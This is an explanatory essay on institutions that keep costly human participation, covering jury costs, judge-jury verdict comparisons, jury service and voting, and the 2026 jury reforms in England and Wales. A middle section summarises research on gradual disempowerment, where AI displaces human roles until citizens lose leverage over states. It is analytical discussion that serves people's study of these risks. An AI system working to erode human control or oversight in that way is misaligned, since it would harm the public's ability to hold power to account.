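# Institutions that deliberately keep costly human participation: juries, citizens' assemblies, compulsory voting, hand counts and conscription

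## What participation mandates are, what they cost and why they are kept

A participation mandate is a rule that requires an institution to use human participants even where there is a cheaper substitute, meaning a professional, statistical or automated method that could do the same task. The jury is the best-known case. Courts in England, the United States and many other countries call up ordinary people, often twelve of them, to decide whether a defendant is guilty. The cheaper substitute is a bench trial, in which one or more judges decide without a jury.

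Several other institutions have the same structure. Conscription obliges citizens to serve in the armed forces, although the state could hire a smaller professional army instead. Compulsory voting obliges them to turn up at elections, usually under threat of a small fine, although the state could count only the votes of those who chose to come. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually balanced to match the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A few officials could write the recommendations for less money. Some election rules require people to count paper ballots by hand, or to check the machines with a risk-limiting audit. In this audit, people check randomly drawn ballots by hand, with a known minimum chance of correcting the result if it is wrong. Some laws also require a person to carry out or approve work that software could do, such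 as making a decision about someone's benefits.

These rules recruit people in different ways. Juries, conscription and compulsory voting are compelled service, and a citizen who stays away breaks the law. Citizens' assemblies use invited service by lot. Their organisers choose people by lottery, a method called sortition, but anyone may decline. Hand counts and human-review laws place the duty on the institution, which must have a person do the task, often an employee. A reviewer on the payroll may hesitate to contradict their employer, while a juror owes the court nothing once the trial ends.

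### Counting the cost

The costs of a mandate are the money in the institution's budget, the time participants lose, the delay, and any change in the number of wrong decisions. Public accounts show the budgeted money but usually omit participants' time.

In a hypothetical trial, a court summons 30 people, picks 12 as jurors and sends the other 18 home after a day. It pays everyone $40 a day. Each of them would otherwise have done work worth $200 a day. The trial lasts five days, but a judge alone would have needed only three. A courtroom with its judge and staff costs $3,000 a day.

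| Extra cost of using a jury | To the court | To society |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve jurors for five days | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Eighteen people for one day | $720 | $3,600 |
| Two more days of courtroom time | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $9,120 | $21,600 |

The $40 fee has no place in the right-hand column, because it only moves money from taxpayers to jurors. What society loses is the work. Jurors and their employers absorb the difference between the two totals, $12,480, and no public account records it. If the court stopped paying the fee it would save $3,120 and society would save nothing. (Wages are a rough measure. A retired juror's week has value too, and a juror who finds the trial fascinating loses less than the table implies.)

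A difference in accuracy between juries and judges could matter far more than all of this. If a wrong verdict does $1 million of harm, a jury makes up for its extra cost of $21,600 per case by getting about 22 more cases right in every thousand than a judge would. If the jury is less accurate, the harm from its additional errors adds to that cost.

Compulsion allows a fee to fall far below the value of people's time. Nobody has to join a citizens' assembly, so those who come presumably think the payment and the experience are worth their weekends, and the organisers' budget is closer to the true cost. With compulsory voting, the budget leaves out the value of voters' time entirely. If a law brings out three million people who would have stayed at home, and each spends half an hour valued at $20 an hour, the uncounted loss is $30 million.

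### The reasons for paying

Defenders of these institutions give six main reasons for bearing such costs, and each calls for different evidence.

A group of lay people may decide better than the professional who would replace them. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how this could happen. If eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 75 per cent of the time. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time would still do better, so the theorem alone cannot show that lay groups outperform professionals. A useful test would compare both methods on the same cases, against an outside standard of truth such as later DNA tests or a full recount. If the lay group does no better, this reason for keeping it fails. Evidence that judges and juries often disagree is not enough, because it does not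 show which of them was wrong.

Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept a decision or body as rightful, and researchers measure it through surveys, experiments or compliance. In the cleanest test, researchers describe the same decision to everyone and vary only who made it. The reaction of people who dislike the decision matters most. The mandate adds legitimacy if they accept the decision more readily from a jury or an assembly than from an official, but not if approval depends only on whether people got what they wanted.

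People could see a convincing sham as legitimate, so philosophers distinguish perceived legitimacy from normative legitimacy, which is a decision's or body's right to be obeyed, whatever people think of it. Some arguments for that right appeal to role-reversibility, the condition that those who judge could themselves be judged under the same rules. Surveys can't establish the right, but observation can test the factual premises of such arguments. For example, if a jury list leaves out the poorer half of a city, that weakens the claim that a defendant faces equals, even if the public is content.

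Another reason for keeping participation mandates is civic education. The participation hypothesis holds that taking part in one civic activity makes people more likely to take part in others. Lotteries make this unusually easy to test, because researchers can compare how much the people who were selected and those who were not go on to vote or volunteer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that when machines draft agreements without human deliberation, the resulting consensus may lack the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and helps make it binding. The paper also warns that citizens who let language models form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences. However, an assembly of a hundred people directly educates only its members, so any benefit to the millions of others has to come from watching or hearing about it.

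Participation may also check power through accountability, the ability of others to demand reasons from those in power and to sanction or block them. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) that liberal democracies rely on friction, with officials arguing with their superiors, demanding justifications and delaying decisions they oppose. Livermore thinks automation may be defensible in Albania, where the government, aiming to end corruption, announced that an AI avatar would select the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. But an algorithm may be unable to distinguish a contract that an official steers to a relative from one that helps bring an emerging community into the political system.

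Livermore is just as doubtful about token humans. Isolated workers in cubicles clicking "approve" keep only formal control. This is nominal participation, in which a human is present but has no real influence on the outcome. Evidence of real influence would be cases in which participants blocked or changed something that powerful people wanted. Near-universal approval suggests that participation is nominal, but it isn't conclusive, since a prosecutor who expects a jury to resist may never bring the charge. Resistance from participants can also delay good policies, and that delay counts as a drawback.

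The last reason is to share burdens fairly. If somebody must give up a week to judge a stranger, or a year to defend the country, perhaps everyone should face the same chance of having to serve. The evidence on this is mostly about who serves. Exemptions that favour the rich count against a mandate on this ground, and so does a flat $40 juror fee when a salaried worker loses no income by serving but a self-employed plumber loses most of a week's.

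Of the six reasons, better decisions is the most vulnerable to technical progress. A substitute that keeps improving may eventually become more accurate than human participants, and an institution that relied on this reason alone would then have no justification for keeping them. The other five reasons can still hold when a substitute does the task better.

### Whether states serve people because they need them

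Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. One source of that alignment is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is the state's need for its citizens' labour, taxes, military service or cooperation, which gives them bargaining power. A government that relies on income tax loses revenue when its people are sick, unschooled or on strike. It also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse to work or to follow orders.

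Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment. AI becomes cheaper and better than people in one function after another, and organisations that keep humans in those functions lose ground to organisations that do not. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, which leaves the state with little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Meanwhile, the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, weakening the laws and attitudes that might have slowed it down. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible without any AI system seizing power, and that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto,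 said of the idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed explanations of why rulers extended the vote and found three that fit their self-interest. First, economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so elites had less to fear from redistribution. Second, large armies and expensive wars required willing recruits and taxpayers, who wanted political rights in exchange, and most European universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Third, industry needed educated workers. The evidence is uneven. Von Knebel finds little correlation between an armed citizenry and democracy, and concedes that schooling might not pay any individual factory owner for decades. The review also concentrates on transitions that rulers initiated or facilitated and leaves out revolutions, which favours explanations based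 on rulers' needs.

The usual modern comparison is with the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens. Such a government does not need a productive population to fund it, so it has little financial reason to build schools or courts. Economists call the poor growth and high poverty common in these countries the resource curse. In the essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to create the same incentives in a stronger form. Oil runs out, and a state still needs people to extract and guard it, whereas AI would keep improving and, together with robots, could replace even the guards and civil servants.

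Rentier states vary widely, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers provide public services to keep the peace when they fear revolt. So people whose taxes the state does not need can still have leverage if they pose a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, because a ruler can withdraw concessions later, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolt less of a threat.

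Norway is the harder case for the argument. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of its state revenue, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. Norway has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The source of the money therefore does not decide the outcome. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent and fairly honest bureaucracy, long before anyone found oil there. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Political scientists also dispute the resource curse, and the evidence does not show that oil always makes countries authoritarian. The comparison supports only the limited claim that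 it is dangerous for a state to stop needing its citizens where institutions are weak, and that strong institutions have sometimes prevented the harm.

### Foresight, law and the limits of a mandate

That is also the main objection to Kulveit and colleagues. People can see the danger coming, and they can pass laws that keep them in control while they still have the votes. They might even have AI advisers to warn them. Duvenaud calls good AI advice "the biggest reason for hope", but gives two reasons for doubt. Everyone may see a disaster approaching and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War. And a government may not let civilians own AI systems that would help them organise an effective protest against it.

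Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects from sociology that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that counteracts the harm. They leave out collective action and countermobilisation, although technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked both, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge, which would make a uniform global outcome less likely.

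This is a fair criticism of any story in which the public just watches. It shows that people will resist, but not that they will win, and Jedlička admits that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers' example has a further problem. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so if AI removes that need, the strikers lose their best leverage just when they try to use it.

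A participation mandate is a law that obliges institutions to keep using people even if they stop needing them. If people lose influence when they are no longer needed, such a law could keep them in their roles, but it would not preserve the need that gave them influence. An army that cannot fight without conscripts must keep them reasonably willing, whereas one that could fight with machines, and takes conscripts only because a statute requires it, can ignore their complaints or ask the legislature to repeal the statute. Duvenaud predicts a similar problem with AI. He told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop and that competition will stop them from keeping that promise.

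Still, a role can be worth keeping even if the state doesn't need the person who fills it. A legal veto works for as long as courts enforce it, and a mandate can keep skills alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters about delegation is whether people can reverse it in practice, and that a nominal right to withdraw it is of little use once they have lost the knowledge and organisation to manage without the machine. Retained expertise, independent fallback systems and rehearsed transitions make it easier to take a task back. A county whose staff count ballots by hand at every election can stop using its machines next year, but one whose staff last did so in 1990 may be unable to, even if it has the same legal right.

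Four questions apply to every participation mandate:

1. What does it cost, once lost time, delay and error join the budget?
2. What is the cheaper substitute, and how well does it do the task?
3. Which of the claimed benefits have researchers actually measured, and how large are they?
4. Did the mandate survive when the substitute arrived, and if so, did the participants keep any real influence?

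## Criminal juries: how their verdicts compare with judges' and what service does to jurors

Courts find jurors by drawing names from public lists, such as the voter register, and sending each person a summons. American courts summon 14.4 per cent of the population every year, according to *Citizens on Call*, a policy paper by the Conference of State Court Administrators. Many of these people never hear a case. In 2016 the federal courts called 194,211 people for jury duty and selected 43,697, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *To Know Courts Is to Love Them?* (Patterson, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

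In an American court, the judge and the lawyers question prospective jurors and remove anyone who seems biased. Each side may also reject a limited number of people without giving a reason. The remaining jurors listen to the evidence; there are usually twelve, plus a few alternates in case somebody falls ill. The judge then explains what the prosecution has to prove and tells them to convict only if it has done so beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors deliberate in private and give no reasons for their verdict. American juries must be unanimous to convict, while English judges can eventually accept a majority of ten to two. If the jurors cannot agree, the jury is "hung" and the prosecutor may try the case again with a new one.

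Nearly every step of a jury trial takes up more people's time than a bench trial would. Arizona reduces the number of people needed by using eight jurors unless the defendant faces death or at least 30 years in prison. But many people who serve never take part in a complete verdict. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, collected records on 13,237 Americans seated as jurors or alternates in civil and criminal trials. About 10,300 of them served on a jury that reached a complete verdict. Most of the others were alternates, sat on hung juries or saw the trial end early, often because the defendant pleaded guilty mid-trial. Requiring agreement also takes time. Hung juries deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached verdicts.

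### Where judges and juries disagree

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked judges presiding over jury trials to write down how they would have decided each case themselves. This came close to the ideal comparison, in which each case would be tried twice, once before a judge and once before a jury. The resulting book, *The American Jury* (1966), draws on reports from 555 judges on 3,576 criminal trials and is still the standard work on the subject.

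Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the comparison on a smaller scale in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, using 318 felony trials from 2000–2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. They asked each judge to record a verdict before the jury returned its own. Unlike Kalven and Zeisel, they also sent questionnaires to the jurors and lawyers.

| Share of trials | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
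|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

(Both columns count half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.)

The similarity is striking, given how much American courts had changed in the meantime. In both periods, the jury was more lenient than the judge in most disagreements. Judges in the later sample would have convicted in 81 per cent of trials, while juries convicted in 68 per cent.

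Juror confusion does not seem to explain the disagreements, because juries disagreed with judges hardly more often in complicated cases than in simple ones. Judge and jury agreed in 76 per cent of the trials whose evidence the judge rated as simple and 81 per cent of those rated as moderately complex. They agreed in only seven of the thirteen rated as highly complex, but thirteen trials are too few to support a conclusion. Complicated law also made little difference.

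The strength of the evidence explains more. Judges rated it from 1, very weak for the prosecution, to 7, very strong. In cases rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65 per cent of the time and juries convicted about half the time. In cases rated 5, the rates were over 90 per cent for judges and nearly 80 per cent for juries. Both convicted more often when the evidence was stronger, but juries required stronger evidence than judges did. In cases rated 3 to 5, juries acquitted 35 defendants whom the judge would have convicted and convicted only ten whom the judge would have acquitted.

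These ratings are not independent of the verdicts. Jurors, for instance, filled in their questionnaires after the trial, and they had acquitted in only two of the 97 cases in which they called the prosecution's evidence strong. People who have just convicted someone may well remember the evidence as strong. But Eisenberg and colleagues also used prosecutors' and defence lawyers' ratings, and judges were still more willing than juries to convict in almost every analysis. The exception was the small group of cases that judges themselves thought weak, where juries were slightly harsher.

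The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and judges might decide differently if their verdicts counted. Agreement varied widely between cities, which the averages don't show. Judges and juries agreed in 88 or 89 per cent of trials in Los Angeles and Phoenix, but in only about 65 per cent in the Bronx and Washington. In Phoenix, juries were, if anything, harsher than judges. These gaps may reflect differences in which cases reach trial rather than in how jurors think. If a city's juries have a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors and defence lawyers will take that into account when they decide which cases to settle, and this changes the mix of cases left for juries.

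### How often juries are right

Nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials, so researchers can't count a jury's mistakes directly. The statistician Bruce Spencer realised that the rate at which judges and juries agree still contains information about accuracy. His *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006) leaves out hung juries, which raises agreement in the four-city sample to 77 per cent.

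Suppose that judge and jury are equally accurate, each reaching the correct verdict with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². Therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

*p* = ½ (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) ≈ 0.87

So the jury is right about 87 per cent of the time. The equation has another solution, 13 per cent, which would mean that judge and jury usually agree because both are wrong. The agreement rate alone can't rule this out, though there is little reason to believe it. The same method gives 89 per cent for the trials of the 1950s.

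The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that judge and jury make mistakes independently. They hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both. If this happens in 10 of every 100 trials, those 10 count as agreements although both verdicts are wrong, which leaves 67 agreements in the other 90. Applying the formula to those 90 gives an accuracy of 85 per cent, or about 76 correct verdicts. Accuracy across all 100 trials is therefore about 76 per cent, 11 points lower than the original estimate, although the rate of agreement is the same. Spencer calculates accuracy for several degrees of dependence. For example, it falls to 82 per cent if shared errors and shared difficulty add 6.5 points to the agreement rate. The figure of 87 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit, provided that judges are at least as accurate as juries.

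That proviso matters, because the agreement rate cannot show which of them is better. A jury that is right 82 per cent of the time and a judge who is right 92 per cent of the time would agree in 77 per cent of cases, and so would a 92 per cent jury and an 82 per cent judge. To separate them, Spencer turned to the ratings of the evidence and fitted statistical models in which each defendant's true status is an unknown to be estimated. In the simpler of the two models that Spencer thought usable, 28 per cent of defendants were not guilty, juries were right 83 per cent of the time and judges 88 per cent. For 1,000 defendants, its estimates work out roughly like this:

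| Per 1,000 defendants | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty but convicted | 70 | 104 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 101 | 14 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 171 | 118 |

On these numbers, the judge makes fewer mistakes but convicts more people who should go free. Using a jury instead would spare 34 of them from conviction but acquit another 87 guilty people. The jury is therefore preferable if a wrongful conviction is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the criminal law's requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt implies that it is much worse.

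The estimates are uncertain, however. The jury's advantage in protecting the innocent is about as large as its margin of error, so it may be due to chance. The judge's advantage in convicting the guilty is less likely to be. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently once it has accounted for guilt and the ratings of the evidence, an assumption that fails if a convincing liar misleads both. Spencer warns against applying the results outside these trials, because the four cities were not a random sample. Finally, a "correct" verdict can be one that matches whether the defendant committed the crime or one that matches whether the prosecution proved it, so acquitting a guilty person on thin evidence is an error only in the first sense.

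Juries have not been shown to make better decisions than judges. The data are consistent with juries being somewhat worse than judges overall, and with their being better at the task that matters most in law.

### Acquitting against the law

In jury nullification, jurors acquit a defendant they believe broke the law because they reject the law or its use in the case. They can do this because a not guilty verdict in an American criminal case is unreviewable, as Pennington and Dolliver (2022) note in *Understanding the effects of jury service on jurors' trust in courts*. A judge can, however, set aside a conviction that the evidence does not support.

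Juries have protected dissenters for centuries by refusing to convict them. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, who had preached in the street. The court fined and jailed the jurors, but one of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and the Chief Justice ruled that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. In 1735 a New York jury acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger of libelling the colony's governor, although the law at the time did not accept truth as a defence. In 1851 a crowd freed Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery, from a Boston courtroom. Federal prosecutors tried several of the rescuers but won no convictions.

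White juries in the American South used the same power to protect racist killers. In 1955 twelve white men in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black boy of fourteen. A few months later the two men described the killing to a magazine, which paid them for it. The state couldn't try them for the murder again. (Even here the label is an inference. Jurors said that the prosecution had failed to prove whose body it was.)

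The US Supreme Court described the criminal jury as a way "to prevent oppression by the Government" in a 1968 decision quoted in *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010). That description fits the Penn and Zenger cases, but Emmett Till's family needed the government's protection, and the jury withheld it. Nullification lets jurors decide whom to spare from punishment, so its effects depend heavily on who gets to serve. The county that tried Till's killers chose jurors from its registered voters, none of whom was Black. The Supreme Court forbade the exclusion of women as a class in 1975, and in 1986 it forbade lawyers to reject jurors because of their race. These rulings make an all-white jury less likely, but they give jurors no better guide to when they should disregard the law.

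American judges generally do not tell jurors that they have the power to nullify the law. In 1972 a federal appeals court approved that silence in a case about protesters who had ransacked the Washington offices of Dow Chemical, a maker of napalm. The majority feared that jurors would nullify more often if judges invited them to. Judge David Bazelon, who called the jury the "spokesman for the community conscience", disagreed and thought that jurors should be told.

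Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so it is hard to say how often they now defy clear evidence. Farrell and Givelber report that Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges to explain each disagreement, and from the answers attributed 54 per cent of the disagreement to different readings of the evidence and 40 per cent to the jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. Kalven and Zeisel thought the two usually worked together, because jurors felt free to follow their sympathies when the evidence was close. If this "liberation hypothesis" is right, juries defy clear evidence much less often than the 40 per cent implies. But these explanations rest on judges' guesses about what jurors were thinking. Farrell and Givelber tested the hypothesis with the jurors' own answers from the four cities, and found that factors outside the law affected judges as well as juries.

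The most suggestive evidence on accountability comes from very small samples. Judges and juries agreed in only four of twelve weapons cases in Washington and seven of thirteen drug-sale cases in the Bronx. Eisenberg and colleagues wonder whether juries resist the mandatory sentences that often come with weapons charges. They also suggest that conviction rates in such cases may be low because prosecutors fall back on a weapons charge when they can't prove anything worse. Any larger effect would be in the cases that prosecutors never bring, which trial records do not include.

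### Voting after jury service

Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, was less interested in the jury's verdicts than in its effect on jurors. He thought service taught them to feel their duties towards society. The modern version of this idea is called the participation hypothesis, and juries are a good test of it because jurors do not volunteer.

*Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) examined whether deliberating on a jury makes people more likely to vote. Jurors have little control over how a trial ends, so if those who reach a verdict later vote more than those who don't, deliberation may be the reason. The study matched 794 jurors from criminal trials in Thurston County, Washington, to official voting records. After adjusting for how often people had voted before, turnout was about 10 percentage points higher among jurors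 who had reached a verdict than among those who had been alternates, sat on hung juries or served on trials that ended early, for example because the defendant pleaded guilty.

The larger study, in 2008, covered eight counties in seven states and matched 8,614 jury records to voting histories. Its comparison group was narrower, containing only jurors whose trial began but ended without deliberation or a guilty plea, for example because of a mistrial or settlement. Gastil and colleagues removed people who had always or never voted, then split the rest into frequent voters and infrequent voters, who had voted in fewer than half of the elections before their service. The typical juror's record covered about five years of elections before service and five years after.

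Later turnout among infrequent voters whose criminal jury reached a verdict was about 4 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and among those on hung juries it was about 7 points higher. It rose by about another point for each additional charge the jury considered. Alternates, who heard the whole trial but did not deliberate, showed no significant gain. These results suggest that deliberating matters more than reaching a verdict. Turnout did not change among frequent voters or civil jurors. A further study in King County, which includes Seattle, also found a rise of 4 to 5 points among infrequent voters who had deliberated.

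The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The finding concerns one of four subgroups, with about 1,400 people. Within that group, the effect of reaching a verdict passes only a lenient statistical test, which would give a false positive up to one time in ten if service had no effect. The evidence for a difference between criminal and civil trials is weaker still. The estimated gain for infrequent voters was 2 points on civil juries and 4 on criminal juries, and given the margins of error, that difference could easily be chance.

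Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, reanalysed the 3,378 civil jurors with voting records and confirmed that deliberating had no overall effect on their voting. But voting rose about 4 points more among jurors who had judged a company or other organisation than among those who had judged only individuals, and about 5 points more under a rule of unanimity than under majority rule. They had expected unanimity to matter because it forces jurors to talk for longer, but almost all of its advantage was among jurors who had never deliberated. All the unanimous juries were also in Colorado and North Carolina, so the difference may only reflect rising turnout in those two states.

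Comparing jurors with other jurors removes the most obvious obstacle to inferring cause, which is that people who answer a summons are more dutiful than people who throw it away. How a trial ends is close to random from a juror's point of view, although a stubborn juror can hang a jury. But the comparison is only between two experiences of jury service. If people whose trial collapses feel that the court has wasted their time, and vote less as a result, deliberation will appear to increase voting even if it had no effect. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from these data how often the same people would have voted had the court never called them.

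Spain drafts citizens by lottery for compulsory service at polling stations, which makes it possible to test whether serving changes people. *Compulsory Civic Duty and Turnout* (2023) reports that those who served were considerably more likely to vote soon afterwards, but that the effect faded within a few months and their political attitudes did not change. Jury service might have a stronger and more lasting effect, because deciding whether a stranger goes to prison is much more absorbing than checking names at a polling station. Still, the Spanish result is the cleanest test of compelled service, and it gives a reason to doubt that any effect of jury service lasts.

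### Trust in the courts

Jurors tend to finish their service with a higher opinion of the court. Pennington and Dolliver surveyed people at one courthouse in the south-eastern United States on the first day of their service and again at the end, using anonymous codes to match the answers. Among 131 jurors who had deliberated on a criminal case, average trust in the local courts rose from 4.17 to 4.88 on a scale of 1 to 7. Most earlier researchers had questioned jurors only after their service, so they could not measure how their views had changed. The quality of the deliberation and satisfaction with the experience best distinguished the jurors whose trust had grown.

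A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of everything else that happens during two weeks at a courthouse, including a friendly welcome from the judge. The 105 people who answered both surveys but never deliberated might have served as a control group, but the test left them out. Many others never returned the second survey or could not be matched to their first, and they may have been less happy. The published figures also contain an error somewhere, because the standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) are given as 4.09 and 3.48, and on a scale from 1 to 7 they cannot go much above 3. The rise in trust may well be real, but this is weak evidence for its size.

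In a national survey in March 2025, Patterson and colleagues similarly found that people who had served on a jury in the previous five years rated their state's courts about 9 percentage points higher on a measure of legitimacy than people who had not. The comparison adjusts for age, education, income, party and several other factors, but it can't adjust for everything that affects who serves. People who despise the courts are more likely to ignore a summons, and lawyers are more likely to reject them if they turn up.

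The perceived legitimacy of verdicts depends more on the opinions of people outside the jury than on those of jurors. In a 2012 poll that Hans and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of Americans said they would trust a jury more than a judge to decide whether a defendant was guilty. This general preference does not show that a victim's family or a convicted defendant accepts an unwelcome verdict more readily because a jury delivered it.

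Few Americans serve on juries. Before 2020 about 9 per cent of adults had served in the previous five years, according to Patterson and colleagues, and by 2025, with far fewer cases going to trial, 4 per cent had. Even if service made each of these recent jurors 7 percentage points more likely to vote, national turnout would rise by less than a third of a point. Juries may also lower turnout, because many American courts draw jurors from the voter rolls and some people avoid registering so that they won't be called. Oliver and Wolfinger (1999), in *Jury Aversion and Voter Registration*, put that loss at less than one percentage point of turnout, far below an earlier estimate of seven, but even a loss of a third of a point would cancel the gain.

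## Jury trial under pressure: legislation in England and Wales, plea bargaining in the United States

Juries hear fewer cases when legislation gives them to someone else, a change the British government set out to make in 2025, or when defendants forgo a jury trial, as most now do in the United States.

In England and Wales, magistrates' courts already deal with more than 90 per cent of criminal cases. Most magistrates are unpaid volunteers who need no legal qualifications. They usually sit in threes with a legal adviser, although a professional district judge can sit alone. Criminal juries sit only in the Crown Court, which always tries murder, rape and other grave crimes. The least serious offences stay with the magistrates. Either court can try "either-way" offences, such as theft and many assaults. Magistrates send an either-way case to the Crown Court if it looks too serious for the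 sentences they can impose. If they are willing to keep it, the defendant can still choose a jury trial.

### From the Leveson review to the October retreat

By autumn 2026 nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, the most on record, and almost a third had waited a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The government had asked Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, to review the criminal courts. In 2025 he recommended that a judge and two magistrates, with no jury, try cases likely to end in a sentence of three years or less, and that judges try some complex cases alone, such as long frauds.

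In December 2025 David Lammy, then justice secretary, announced a plan that went further than Leveson's. A judge would try the cases of three years or less alone, without the two magistrates Leveson had proposed in place of the twelve jurors. On 7 January 2026 the opposition asked the Commons to reject the plan and lost the vote.

The government introduced the Courts and Tribunals Bill on 25 February 2026, and MPs approved it in principle on 10 March by 304 votes to 203. New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026) reported that ten Labour MPs had rebelled and 90 had not voted. A protest letter that week had 3,236 signatories, including 22 retired judges and a former director of public prosecutions.

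By October there was a new prime minister and a new justice secretary, Alex Norris. On 3 October Magistrates' Blog's *Jury Reforms Remain on the Table* (2026) relayed news that Norris would press ahead with the reforms. The magistrate who writes the blog stood to gain power from them, but thought that faster and cheaper was not necessarily better. The next day Norris dropped the most disputed part, saying "I have heard the strength of feeling", but the rest of the criminal court package remained.

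| Measure in the February 2026 bill | After October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Judge-alone trial in the Crown Court for either-way cases likely to bring three years or less | Dropped |
| Judge-alone trial for long, technical fraud and financial cases | Kept |
| End of the defendant's right to choose a jury in either-way cases | Kept |
| Rise in magistrates' maximum sentence from 12 months to 18, and possibly 24 later | Kept |
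| End of the automatic right to appeal from the magistrates' court to a full rehearing | Kept |

The bill takes more cases from juries by sending them to magistrates than through the change in the first row, which drew the headlines. The government expected about a third of Crown Court trials to move to the magistrates' courts, and about a quarter of the remainder to go to a judge alone. Of every 100 trials, about 33 would move to magistrates, 17 would go to a judge alone and 50 would keep their jury. The October decision returns the 17 to juries, so if the transfer to magistrates goes ahead as planned, juries will lose about a third of their trials instead of half, plus a small number of frauds.

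The Commons passed the amended bill on 13 October by 301 votes to 193, with two Labour MPs against, according to Ayes and Noes' *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords, where UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) lists the second reading on 27 October, committee debates on 10 and 16 November, and the report stage, when peers can vote on amendments again, on 1 December. After that the bill still needed a third reading in the Lords, and any changes by peers would have to go back to the Commons.

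Earlier Labour governments tried and failed to restrict jury trials. In 1999 the home secretary, Jack Straw, introduced a bill to end defendants' right to choose a jury. The House of Lords rejected it, as *Jury trial saved* reported in Liability Risk and Insurance, and rejected his second attempt in 2000. In 2003 Parliament allowed judges to try serious frauds alone, but only if both houses voted again to bring the rule into force. They never did, and Parliament repealed the rule in 2012. The measures Norris kept in October 2026 include both of these restrictions.

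### How much time the reforms would save

Ministers said that the original package would reduce demand on the Crown Court by almost 20 per cent by 2028/29. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had estimated in January 2026 that the plans would save less than 10 per cent of the court's time. Most of the gap arises because the January estimate covered only the effect of halving the number of jury trials, whereas the ministry's figure covers every reform in the bill. In its later review of the bill, *Beyond reasonable doubt*, the institute called the ministry's modelling sound and attributed the remaining difference to a changed forecast of demand.

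It had more doubts about the ministry's inputs to the model. The ministry assumed that magistrates would keep 85 to 95 per cent of trials in which the likely sentence is under two years. The ministry based this on the years when magistrates could impose at most six months, and on the share of those short sentences that they imposed. But their limit rose to twelve months in late 2024, and since then they have imposed only about 30 per cent of sentences between six and twelve months. Some of those cases began before the change, so the share may rise. Even so, 30 per cent is far below 85, and cases likely to bring one to two years in prison are more serious still. If magistrates go on sending most of them to the Crown Court, much of the saving disappears.

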